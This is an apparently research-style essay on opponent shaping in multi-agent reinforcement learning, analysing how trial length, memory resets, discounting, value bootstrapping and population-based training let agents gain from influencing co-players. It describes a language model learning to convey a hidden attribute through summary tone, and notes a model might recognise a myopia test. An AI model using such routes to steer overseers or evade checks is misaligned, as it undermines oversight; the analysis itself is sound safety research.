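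Coin Game is a poor test of memory. The Good Shepherd scores highest there, apparently because the players' last moves can be inferred from the board. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has almost certainly just gone for the other's coin. Khan and colleagues conclude that simple shaping strategies work in Coin Game without history or context. M-FOS's success there is therefore weak evidence that its outer memory contributed much.

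The comparison also can't isolate the effect of context because, besides lacking context, the Good Shepherd has at most one round of history and a smaller network (416 parameters in the matrix games, against Shaper's 1,104). Separating the effects of context and history requires an ablation that removes one and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

### Shaper without context

Khan and colleagues report two ablations. In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned −0.8 per round and its co-player earned −2.0. The version labelled as having no context earned −1.25, and its co-player earned −1.75.

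I wouldn't rely much on this result. The scores come from a test where the co-player stops learning after two episodes, so they largely measure how well each agent exploits a fixed co-player. It is also unclear what the second agent was. The results table labels it Shaper without context, but the experiment's description and graph compare Shaper with The Good Shepherd. If the table's −1.25 belongs to The Good Shepherd, the difference in scores reflects both the loss of nearly all memory and a change of network. In either case, −1.25 is well above the −2 for mutual defection.

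The matching pennies ablation is cleaner. The researchers reset Shaper's hidden state between episodes and kept the summed return, which is the bottom left cell of the two-by-two table. They did this with very short and fairly long episodes:

| Rounds per episode | Shaper | Shaper, memory reset every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper's labels are confusing here too. Its results table lists the second agent as Shaper "w/o History", which would mean that the agent had lost its memory of the current episode. That label is wrong, because resetting between episodes can only remove context, and context is what the agent lacks according to both the description of the experiment and the caption to the training curves. One sentence in the results also describes the 2 as a number of episodes, but the set-up and the caption show that it is the length of each episode.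 The ablation table gives no spread across runs.

A small calculation shows why episode length could matter this much. Suppose the agent wins by matching, and the co-player currently plays one side 70% of the time. An agent that knew the favoured side could earn an average of 0.4 per round. If the agent's memory is cleared and the episode has two rounds, it has to guess in the first and can only copy the co-player's first move in the second. It then matches with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, for an expected gain of 0.16 in the second round and an average of 0.08 over both. With 100 rounds, the agent can count the co-player's moves. After 19 rounds, the more frequent move is the favoured side about 97% of the time, so the agent can exploit the bias for most of the episode and average close to 0.4.

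A long episode lets the agent rebuild much of what the reset deleted. The agent can find out how the co-player plays now, which reflects everything the co-player has learned, though it can't recover how the co-player played three episodes ago. Khan and colleagues similarly conclude that history can encode a co-player's learning dynamics in some environments.

The agent in the 100-round runs may have been shaping its co-player, but this is less certain than the paper suggests. It might have steered the co-player towards habits it could exploit later, or it might have detected the co-player's current bias in each episode and played against it. The second behaviour earns reward within the episode, so an agent with E = 1 could learn it too. Training the same agent with the same resets, but with its return cut off at the end of each episode, would help distinguish the two.

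### The ablations of ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues ran an experiment close to that control. They gave one of two naive language-model agents outcome counts for the current episode. The counts reset every 20 rounds, and both agents still learned from single-episode returns. In matching pennies, the agent with the counts averaged −0.05 and its co-player 0.05, so the extra history gave it no detectable advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, both ended in mutual defection, as before. This doesn't fully settle the doubt about Shaper, because naive agents in matching pennies kept choosing heads and tails at close to even odds, which left little bias to exploit.

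The same experiment nearly produced a false positive in chicken, a game in which each player can swerve or go straight and both do badly if neither swerves. Extra memory looked useful because of where training happened to begin. The agent with counts averaged 2.60 to its co-player's 1.38, and 80% of runs ended in the outcome it preferred, but the researchers noticed that play had started out tilted towards that outcome. When they changed the co-player's action labels, which changed how the language model played at the start, every run ended in the co-player's preferred outcome, and the agent with counts got 1.00 to the co-player's 3.00.

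Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that richer observations alone don't produce shaping. That is fair, but unlike their shaper, the agent with counts had both its memory and its return reset every episode, so we can't tell from its failure which difference mattered.

In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Garcia Segura and colleagues removed memory from the shaper itself, according to a summary on the website PaperNotes. In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping failed when they removed context alone and when they removed history and context together. The summary gives no scores. Its claim that both kinds of memory are necessary goes beyond the two conditions it lists, because neither removes history alone.

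If the summary is right, the result seems to conflict with The Good Shepherd, which shapes naive learners in the same game using only the last joint action. ShapeLLM without context still has that information. Trial length is one plausible reason for the difference. A fixed policy has to wait for the co-player to adapt, and The Good Shepherd had 50 learning steps to recover its early losses, while ShapeLLM had only four that could affect its return. Being able to change strategy during the trial may matter much more when there is so little time. This is only a guess, because the learners and training methods also differ.

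### A reset with nothing to interrupt

Resetting memory weakens shaping in some games but doesn't prevent it. The reset seems to weaken shaping most when episodes are too short to reveal the co-player's current policy and the game punishes predictable play. A designer who wants to remove the incentive to shape has to exclude reward earned after the co-player's update from the agent's return.

An agent can learn to shape a co-player that learns within an episode, even when the agent's return is cut at the end of that episode. Weis and colleagues first trained a sequence model against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, until it could identify its opponent during a 100-round episode and settle on the best response. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it, with an ordinary single-episode return and no memory of earlier episodes. The new agent learned to extort the frozen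 model, exploiting the way it adapted to make it cooperate on unfair terms. This is the top left cell of the two-by-two table, where both settings work against shaping. The frozen model's parameters never updated, so there was no update at which a memory reset could have interrupted the influence.

Another experiment by Weis and colleagues suggests that the influence depends on the co-player's use of history. Agents trained against both each other and a mixture of fixed strategies normally learned to cooperate. The researchers attribute this to each agent's attempts to extort the other as it adapts. When they told the agents at the start of each episode whom they were facing, the agents no longer had to infer this from play and ended up defecting against each other.

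## How long a trial must be before influence pays

A return that spans several co-player updates includes the later rewards from shaping, but shaping usually lowers the agent's reward at first, and the trial can end before the agent has made up the loss. If it does, training favours the same behaviour as with E = 1. Whether five episodes or fifty are enough depends on how much reward the agent gives up to influence the co-player, how much it gains from that influence and how fast the co-player learns.

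### A worked example

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. In each episode, the shaper either rewards or exploits its co-player. It receives 3p − 1 if it rewards and 3p if it exploits, where p is the probability that the co-player cooperates in that episode. The co-player starts at p = 0.5 and updates after every episode, raising p by 0.02 if it was rewarded and lowering p by 0.02 if it was exploited.

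Compare the two choices in episode e, with all later choices held fixed. If the shaper rewards, p is 0.04 higher in every later episode than if it exploits. There are E − e later episodes, and each pays 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 more, so the net gain from rewarding is

$$0.12\,(E-e)-1.$$

This is positive only when E − e is above 8.33, so at least nine episodes must remain after the current one. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, the gain from rewarding in one episode doesn't depend on the choices in the others. The best plan therefore rewards in every episode that has nine or more to follow and exploits in the rest. (In trials longer than 34 episodes this plan would push p past 1, and the arithmetic changes.)

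| Trial length E | Best plan | Return from best plan | Return from always exploiting | Return from always rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | exploit throughout | 6.90 | 6.90 | 3.10 |
| 9 | exploit throughout | 11.34 | 11.34 | 6.66 |
| 10 | reward once, then exploit | 12.38 | 12.30 | 7.70 |
| 20 | reward for 11 episodes, then exploit for 9 | 26.08 | 18.60 | 21.40 |

At E = 10, shaping raises the return by less than 1%, which an agent learning from noisy returns could easily miss. At E = 20, it raises the return by 40%. The incentive to shape begins at the threshold, but an agent may not discover it in training until the trial is much longer. Every best plan also ends in exploitation, and trained shapers likewise tend to exploit a co-player once it cooperates.

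An agent that can't change its behaviour between episodes needs a longer trial, because it must also reward its co-player in the last nine episodes, when doing so loses more than it gains. Over E episodes, rewarding throughout gains 0.12 × E(E − 1)/2 and loses E, so it beats exploiting throughout only from E = 18. This may be part of why The Good Shepherd's fixed policies shaped their co-players while ShapeLLM without context reportedly did not.

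### How fast the co-player learns

Write c for the cost of rewarding, b for what the shaper earns per unit of p, and d for how far one update moves p in either direction. Rewarding in the first episode pays when

$$E>1+\frac{c}{2bd}.$$

When the co-player's step is d = 0.02, the shortest trial that rewards shaping is E = 10. Doubling the step to 0.04 lowers this minimum to E = 6, and halving it to 0.01 raises it to E = 18. At E = 8, training would therefore favour shaping a co-player that moves by 0.04 but not one that moves by 0.02, so a designer could cross the threshold by changing only the co-player's learning rate. If d is above 1/6, even E = 2 is enough, so only E = 1 removes the incentive at every learning speed.

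The learning rate in a configuration file is a poor substitute for d. Lu and colleagues use trials of 100 episodes in all their matrix games, and in the prisoner's dilemma they give the naive learner a step size of 1. Lee and colleagues point out that this step size is equivalent to 25 if the learner's value is an average per round instead of a discounted sum. They trained their own method with naive learners whose step sizes were between 1 and 10 on the per-round scale, so the learner in their tournament, at 25, learned faster than any of those. Two set-ups with the same E and the same listed learning rate can therefore lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

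A designer can measure the relevant quantities instead:

1. Choose two frozen policies for the agent, one that treats the co-player well and one that exploits it.
2. Let identical copies of the co-player play one episode against each policy and make one update.
3. Play the same agent policy against both updated copies. The difference in the agent's return takes the place of 0.12.
4. Take what the kinder policy gave up in the first episode in place of the cost of 1, and divide it by that difference. The result is roughly how many later episodes the agent needs.

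This estimate assumes that the effect of one update lasts. If instead only a fraction r of the gap in p remains after each further update, the later gains in the example add up to at most 0.12/(1 − r), which exceeds the loss of 1 only if r is above 0.88. With r = 0.8, the gains never exceed 0.6, so no trial is long enough to make up the loss.

The estimate can also be too high. Some learners have a tipping point, beyond which their own updates take them the rest of the way to the behavior the agent is pushing them toward, so a small early push can bring far more reward than one update suggests. A designer who wants to keep shaping unprofitable therefore shouldn't assume that nine is safe just because the measured threshold is ten.

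### Discounting across episodes

Ending the trial limits how far ahead the return reaches. A designer can also discount later episodes by multiplying the return from t episodes ahead by βᵗ. This β is separate from γ, which discounts rewards within an episode.

In a trial that never ends, rewarding once in the example adds 0.12 to every later episode, for a discounted total of 0.12 × β/(1 − β). If we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on p, this exceeds the immediate loss of 1 when β is above 1/1.12, or about 0.893. With a discount of 0.85, shaping isn't worthwhile in a trial of any length. With 0.9, it is worthwhile only in trials of at least 26 episodes, compared with ten when there is no discount. The threshold also depends on the co-player's speed, falling to about 0.81 if each update moves p by 0.04 and rising to about 0.94 if each moves it by 0.01.

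Lu and colleagues list an outer discount of 0.99 for the versions of M-FOS that they train with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. In an endless trial, this discount would give all later episodes a combined weight of 99 undiscounted ones, far more than the 8.33 the example needs. In M-FOS's actual trial of 100 episodes, the combined weight is about 62. In its 16-episode Coin Game trials, it is about 14, against 15 with no discount, so the end of the trial, rather than the discount, limits how far ahead the agent looks. The 0.99 appears only in the paper's tables of settings, while the general objective in the main text is an undiscounted sum.

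*Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) uses the discount as its main control. Its method, MeVa, learns to predict the discounted sum of returns over all of the players' future learning steps. Each player then changes its policy to raise this prediction instead of its current return.

Cooijmans and colleagues show the effect of the discount in the Logistic Game, where each player's whole policy is a single number. The game has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the same one, but neither can reach it alone. Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is closer to where they start. With a higher discount, pairs of MeVa players reach the better outcome from more starting points, and above 0.9 they reach it from every point tested. LOLA, which looks one learning step ahead, enlarges this set of starting points only slightly. Making its imagined step bigger doesn't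 help much, probably because the players need to keep responding to each other over many small steps.

The 0.9 in that game and the 0.893 in the example are close only by coincidence. Cooijmans and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that the discount's meaning changes significantly with the learning rate and with how the networks represent policies. They also train one predictor on many discounts at once, and multiply each return by one minus the discount. Without that correction, a higher discount would produce larger predictions and gradients, and so also speed up learning. Anyone comparing runs with different outer discounts has to rule out the same side effect.

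MeVa also shows that the objective can extend beyond the end of a simulated run. Its runs are finite, but its training target adds the predicted value of the state the players have reached, which covers all later steps. Reinforcement learning code often adds a similar prediction when it cuts off an episode early. If it does so at the end of each run, the objective can extend well past the number of episodes the agent plays.

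### What a longer trial costs

The most obvious drawback of a long trial is the computation it requires. Every sample of the trained agent's return requires the co-player to learn E times, and these updates have to happen in order. In their rerun of M-FOS on matrix games, Lee and colleagues made 1,024 outer updates, each using 4,096 trials of 100 episodes. That comes to about 420 million co-player updates, which is feasible because each one is an exact gradient step on a policy with only a few parameters.

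Garcia Segura and colleagues used a small language model in their experiments, with about two billion parameters, to save computation. Each co-player update fine-tunes this model, so moving from 5 episodes per trial to 100 would require twenty times as many fine-tuning steps for every update to the shaper.

Longer trials also make returns noisier. Suppose the shaper in the example still chooses at random in every episode, and we want to know whether rewarding in episode 1 increased its return. Its later random choices also change p, and their effects build up over the rest of the trial. The last column below gives the number of trials needed for the average difference in return between rewarding and not rewarding in episode 1 to reach twice its standard error.

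| Trial length E | Gain from rewarding in episode 1 | Standard deviation due to later choices | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.91 | about 2,060 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 1.44 | about 20 |
| 100 | 10.88 | 29.7 | about 120 |

Just above the threshold, the gain is so small that it is hard to detect through the noise. At E = 100 the gain is large, but the noise has grown faster than the gain. Measured in episodes rather than trials, the agent needs about 20,600 to detect it at E = 10, 400 at E = 20 and 12,000 at E = 100. These figures are specific to the example, but they suggest that the easiest trial length to learn from is some way above the threshold and well below the longest a designer could run.

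Methods that differentiate through the co-player's learning can also have exploding gradients over a long chain of updates, because each update can amplify a small change made earlier. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to the changes their learning rule makes and reinforcing the noisy changes that precede higher returns. To limit the variance, they run four trials from the same starting policies and compare each with the average of the other three.

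Evolution strategies also avoid differentiating through the trial, since they need only its total return. Souly and colleagues chose them because they suit the long timescale of trials and run easily in parallel. Khan and colleagues conclude that only evolutionary training was effective in their long gridworld games. Simpler games may not require it. Lu and colleagues successfully trained M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma with a policy gradient over trials of 100 episodes, although they calculated each episode's return exactly, which removes much of the noise. Evolution strategies need a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues trained Shaper on matrix games by testing 1,000 altered copies of the agent in each generation, each against ten co-players for 50 episodes, so one change to the agent's parameters took 500,000 co-player updates.

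### What theory says about the horizon

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much experience M-FOS needs in principle, using R-FOS, a simplified version that replaces the neural networks with tables. To explore, R-FOS assigns the maximum reward to any choice it has tried too few times, so it keeps trying that choice until it has enough data.

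Fung and colleagues put an upper bound on the number of steps at which the learner still does noticeably worse than the best policy. They consider two kinds of shaper, one of which observes the players' current policy parameters. The number of possible situations for this shaper doesn't depend on the length of the trial, and the horizon affects the bound only through the discount factor β, as 1/(1 − β)⁶. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a million.

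The other shaper observes the record of past play. Its bound grows in proportion to

$$\frac{(|S||A|)^{2nh}}{(1-\beta)^6},$$

where |S| is the number of states in the underlying game, |A| the number of actions per player, n the number of players, and h the length of the record. In a full trial, h is the number of rounds per episode multiplied by the number of episodes. In one-shot matching pennies, with one state, two actions and two players, each extra round of history multiplies the bound by 2⁴, or 16. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with five states and two actions, one extra episode of 20 rounds multiplies it by 10⁸⁰.

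No real shaper needs anything like that much data, because the bound covers a learner that treats every possible history as unrelated to every other. A recurrent network generalises across similar histories, and ShapeLLM reduces its history to four counts. The bound is more useful for comparing the two shapers, since it grows exponentially with the length of the record a shaper remembers but only polynomially with how far ahead it looks.

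Fung and colleagues tested their result in matching pennies and report that it agrees with the predicted factor of 16. The test is narrow because it used three seeds and varied how many of its last steps of play the agent could see (two, three or four), not the length of the trial. The version that observes policy parameters needed too much computer memory to run even in this game.

### The lengths researchers use

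Trial length varies widely in published work, and the papers seldom explain their choice. The last column below divides the total weight on later episodes by the weight on the first, for comparison with the 8.33 later episodes that shaping needs in the example. The M-FOS figure assumes that the discount applies once per episode.

| Work and setting | E | Rounds per episode | Weights across episodes | Later episodes, relative to the first |
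|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, M-FOS in matrix games | 100 | endless, with γ = 0.96 | discount of 0.99 | 62.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, M-FOS in Coin Game | 16 | 16 | discount of 0.99 | 13.9 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues, ShapeLLM | 5 | 20 | equal | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues, DUOS in matrix games | 100 | 20 | average over four horizons | 24.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, DUOS in Coin Game | 16 | 16 | equal | 15 |

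ShapeLLM's trials last five episodes, which is too short for shaping the example's co-player to be worthwhile unless its p moves by more than about 0.042 per update. ShapeLLM nevertheless shaped its co-players, earning 3.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma compared with 0.10 for the naive learner. Its co-players may have learned fast. But influence could also have built up across trials, because Garcia Segura and colleagues describe setting the players' initial policies at the start of training, not at the start of each trial. Their result therefore doesn't establish that five episodes are enough with a fresh co-player.

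The objective for DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, doesn't commit to a single horizon. Lee and colleagues take the agent's average value from its starting policy up to its policy after 10 updates, then do the same for 25, 50 and 100 updates, and average the four results. The policy after k updates therefore has the weight

$$w_k=\frac14\sum_{h\ge k}\frac{1}{h+1},\qquad h\in\{10,25,50,100\}.$$

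Early policies count towards all four averages and late ones only towards the longest:

| Policies after | Weight on each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 updates | 0.0397 | 44% |
| 11 to 25 updates | 0.0170 | 25% |
| 26 to 50 updates | 0.0074 | 18% |
| 51 to 100 updates | 0.0025 | 12% |

Lee and colleagues chose these weights so that the rule would adapt quickly without getting worse later. An agent that gives up reward early to influence the co-player's learning has to make up for a loss that counts sixteen times as much as the same amount near the end. In the example it would still do so easily, because the later episodes together carry 24 times the weight of the first. Heavier early weights make slow shaping less attractive without making the objective myopic.

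The rule did perform well over short periods. When Lee and colleagues scored their prisoner's dilemma tournament after only 10 episodes, DUOS still came first, earning 1.95 per round compared with 2.18 over 50 episodes. They didn't train a version with equal weights in this game, so we don't know how much the weighting contributed.

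## Where to reset, and how influence gets past a reset

A designer can set E = 1 and still end up training an agent to shape its co-player. Cutting the return changes one calculation, but the agent can get credit for its influence in other ways, such as through a value estimate that predicts later rewards or a rule that keeps whichever agent has scored best after many episodes. These are the things a designer can reset, in the order they usually come up:

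| Reset | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the return at the co-player's update | direct credit for rewards after the update | value estimates that predict those rewards, and selection by later results |
| Stop value estimates at the same cut | credit for predicted rewards after the update | selection by later results |
| Clear the agent's memory | what the agent knows of the co-player's earlier play | the agent's effect on the co-player, and any credit for it |
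| Restore or replace the co-player | the lasting effect on the co-player | learning within an episode, and anything the restore misses |
| Rotate agents among co-players | most of the agent's own benefit from its influence | the influence, which now helps or harms other agents |

Credit for future rewards has to stop at the co-player's update, and limiting how far ahead the agent looks doesn't guarantee this. Farquhar et al. describe a sliding window that credits each action with the rewards of the next M steps. If an episode has 20 rounds and M is 5, an action in round 16 gets credit for round 21, which comes after the co-player has updated. Actions in rounds 17 to 20 get credit for even more of the next episode's rewards. The windows also overlap, so rewards beyond one window can still affect how the agent learns to play inside it. Farquhar et al. expect this to be more benign than optimising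 the whole sum of rewards, but say its effects are hard to predict.

### Value estimates that reach past the cut

Many algorithms bootstrap, which means they train a value function to estimate the future return from a state and use its estimate in place of rewards they haven't yet observed. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the training target is r + γv(s′), where v is the value function. When the game really ends, the target is just r.

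Code often ends an episode for convenience, though, and then the right target is less obvious. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if a time limit isn't part of the task, the target should still include v(s′) when time runs out. They trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. *Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for Gymnasium, a popular library of training environments, also describes using the final state's value when an episode stops early. This makes sense for a robot that should keep hopping. But if a designer ends each episode at the co-player's update and the code treats that as a time limit, including v(s′) can bring back the credit that the cut was meant to remove.

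The amount of credit that returns to the agent depends on the value function's inputs. In the trial-length example, rewarding the co-player once takes 1 from the agent's return and adds 0.12 to it in every later episode. Suppose E = 1, but the code adds a value estimate at the cut, discounts it by 0.9 per episode, and gives the value function the co-player's probability of cooperating. An accurate estimate then credits the agent with 0.12 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1.08 of later reward, slightly more than the 1 it gave up. With a discount of 0.99, the credit is 11.88. If none of the inputs reflects what the co-player has learned, the estimate is the same for a well-treated co-player as for an exploited one, and the agent gets no credit for the difference.

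Pardo and colleagues also describe a milder leak, which occurs even when the final target is correct. A value function that doesn't take the remaining time as an input gives a state the same value whether one step is left or many, so an agent may head for a goal it can't reach in time. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, avoids this because it uses complete returns instead of estimates. In a shaping set-up, this leak would make the agent play as if the episode were longer, but it wouldn't credit the agent for changing the co-player's parameters, because no target would link one episode to the next.

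Farquhar and colleagues prove an extreme version of the bootstrapping result. If an agent maximises only its next reward, but that reward includes the value of continuing optimally, its policy is optimal over the full horizon. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training can perform well. It also means that a designer can cut the return to a single step without removing any of the long-term incentive.

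For this reason, their method estimates the future from an overseer's judgement rather than from observed outcomes. One of their experiments shows why this matters. A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality predicts the correct decision. When the researchers cut the return after the rewriting step, the model did not learn to pass nationality through. When they then scored each rewrite by the decision a frozen model made from it, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Its return still covered one step, but the reward for that step now depended on the frozen model's later decision. The same would be true of a shaping set-up that scored an episode by simulating how the updated co-player would play.

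### Restoring or replacing the co-player

Restoring the co-player after every episode removes the lasting effect itself. If the code puts back the original co-player, φ₁, each time and the agent carries no memory forward, the objective becomes

$$J_E(\theta)=E\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta,\phi_1)\right].$$

With this reset, adding episodes multiplies the objective without changing which policy is best. No lasting influence remains to affect value estimates or selection by later results either, so this is the strongest of the five resets.

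A reset only works if it restores everything that affects the co-player's learning. Many optimisers keep running averages of recent gradients, and some learners store old games to train on again. If the code restores only the parameters, the previous episode can still affect the co-player's next update. A reset between episodes also can't prevent learning during an episode. The co-players trained by Weis and colleagues adapt in context, so to block this influence a designer would have to clear their context partway through an episode, which would also stop them adapting.

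The larger problem is that a co-player restored after every episode never gets beyond its first update. A designer who wants the agent to meet experienced co-players could train them against some other agent, save them at several stages, and draw from those copies. The agent would then face co-players whose earlier learning it had no part in. This isn't possible when the co-players are people or a deployed system that others control.

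### An agent that plays against its own past

Krueger and colleagues tested in 2020 whether cutting the return is enough when everything else persists. Their test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last step | −1 | −1/2 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. The agent's previous action plays the same role as a co-player's parameters in shaping, because in both cases the agent can give up reward now to improve its future circumstances. The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets c, its probability of cooperating. It trains with a discount of 0, so it is meant to defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

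With REINFORCE alone, agents learned to defect. An agent that cooperated on the last step gets an extra 1 whatever it does now, and this bonus reinforces whichever action it takes. The boosts to cooperating and defecting cancel on average, because the policy draws its new action without seeing the last one. Cooperating still lowers the current reward by 1/2, which pushes the agent towards defecting.

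Krueger et al. then added an outer loop, which acts after every T steps of ordinary learning. They tried two outer loops, which differ in what they reward.

### Why an interval of one can be long enough

For an agent with a fixed c, the expected reward on any step is the probability that its last action was to cooperate, minus c/2, minus 1/2. Suppose the action before the interval began had nothing to do with the current policy, and was cooperation with probability q. On the remaining T − 1 steps, the last action came from the policy itself, so the summed reward is

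$$q+(T-1)c-\frac{T}{2}c-\frac{T}{2}=\left(\frac{T}{2}-1\right)c+q-\frac{T}{2}.$$

The slope in c is T/2 − 1. It is negative at T = 1, zero at T = 2 and positive from T = 3. If the same policy also produced the action before the interval, q equals c and the sum becomes

$$\frac{T}{2}c-\frac{T}{2}.$$

Now the slope is T/2, which is positive even at T = 1. The agent gets a better score without looking any further ahead, because agents that usually cooperate also tend to start from a better position.

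The first outer loop was another copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to raise the summed reward over the last T steps. REINFORCE credits only actions inside the interval and takes the starting position as given, so the first formula applies. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation with this outer loop only when T was greater than 1. This fits the formula, although at T = 2 the formula predicts no push toward or away from cooperation.

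The other outer loop was population-based training (PBT), a method for tuning many learners at once. After each interval, PBT ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes each learner's settings (here, the learning rate). PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1. Shorter intervals and larger populations both made cooperation more common.

PBT compares whole learners, so a learner that usually cooperates benefits from its own past cooperation. This effect is very strong because Krueger et al. ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval, not by the sum. In the payoff table, every learner that cooperated on the previous step scores at least 0, and every learner that defected scores at most −1/2. The ranking therefore depends first on the previous action, and the current action only breaks ties.

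This also explains why shorter intervals produced more cooperation. The expected reward on the last step rises by 1/2 per unit of c at any interval of two or more, and at T = 1 if the same policy chose the previous action. A longer interval gives REINFORCE more steps to push learners towards defection before PBT next intervenes, without strengthening the preference for higher c. Relying on a short interval to keep an outer loop short-sighted could therefore make the problem worse.

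Krueger et al. illustrate the process with five agents that always cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. There is no inner learning, and T = 1. They work through the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. Continuing with the same rules shows defection dying out:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What PBT then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
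| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 3 over agent 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 3 over agent 2 |
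| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | nothing changes |

A defector outscores the others for one step and then has to play against its own earlier defection. PBT copies it once before its score falls, but then replaces both defectors with cooperators.

A second test shows that the leak isn't limited to reinforcement learning. A program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the program's expected squared error now but lowers its error later. Programs almost never learned to do this with ordinary training, but they often did when trained with PBT in large populations.

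### Q-learning without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation among Q-learning agents with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With a discount of 0, each estimate is the average reward that has followed the action, so the calculation doesn't include later rewards. Even so, agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of the first five runs.

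The averages mislead the agent because its actions come in streaks. During a streak of cooperation, nearly every cooperative action follows another and earns 0. An occasional defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting until the agent switches. Each defection that follows another then earns −1/2, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In these runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07. An agent that cooperates with long-run frequency c averages (c − 1)/2 per step. Setting this equal to −0.07 gives c = 0.86, which is within the observed range.

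The result is more fragile than three runs out of five suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs that included the first five, 10 agents cooperated. The researchers also started each agent in the cooperative state with an invented memory of having defected and earned −1/2. Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount of 0 does not guarantee myopia, but it gives little idea of how often non-myopic behavior would arise by chance.

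### Rotating the agents

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy they call context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the position of the next learner to enter that copy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the bonus of 1 now depends on another learner's action. Cooperating only lowers a learner's own reward, by 1/2 per step, so the slope of its summed reward over T steps changes from T/2 to −T/2. PBT further discourages cooperation because it ranks learners against each other, and a cooperator raises a rival's score.

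Krueger et al. note that if N is larger than the interval, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop acts. Rotation therefore has to be fast relative to the outer loop. Their own game would need a weaker condition, since each action affects only the next step. But an old update can affect a co-player's parameters for a long time, so an agent that returned to the same co-player within the interval could still get some of the benefit.

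Swapping brought both tests close to the results without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Repeat visits can't explain this, because N is ten times the interval. Luck is a plausible explanation. After swapping, a learner's rank depends mainly on whether the previous occupant cooperated, which gives no information about the learner itself. In a population of 10, PBT overwrites two learners after every step, so a few lucky cooperators can spread quickly. Their copies may also follow one another through the environments and benefit from each other's cooperation.

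The same weakness would appear if a designer rotated several copies of one agent among co-players and trained the shared parameters on the copies' total return over many episodes. Each copy would lose the benefit of its own influence, but other copies would gain it when they met the influenced co-players, and their returns would count toward training the shared policy. Rotation works only when the agents that swap co-players are scored separately.

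### Where swapping failed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing a user an article increases that user type's interest in the topic. User types that like what they see visit more often, and the others visit less. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts which article each user will click. PBT tuned no settings in this experiment. Every 10 steps, it replaced the least accurate of 20 recommenders with a copy of the most accurate.

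Over 20 trials, PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Greater accuracy alone might cause more change, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with PBT had caused more change when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in users or their interests when PBT was running, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger et al. consider swapping inappropriate here because the 20 simulated audiences start out identical but drift apart, so a recommender that suits one may suit another badly. The same difficulty would arise with co-players that have learned different things, and they are likely to differ more the longer they have been learning separately.

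All of these experiments used very simple learners, and in the prisoner's dilemma each policy had only one parameter. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, a later proposal from the same research, suggests fine-tuning a language model in the prisoner's dilemma with a discount of 0 and checking whether it learns to cooperate. It reports no results, and it notes that a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

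### The episode on paper and the span under pressure

These leaks come from a gap between two meanings of "episode" that Joe Carlsmith distinguishes in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. In the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*, he defines the *intuitive* episode as whatever natural unit the designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized* episode is the span over which training actively pressures the model to care about consequences. Training won't penalise a model for ignoring everything after that span.

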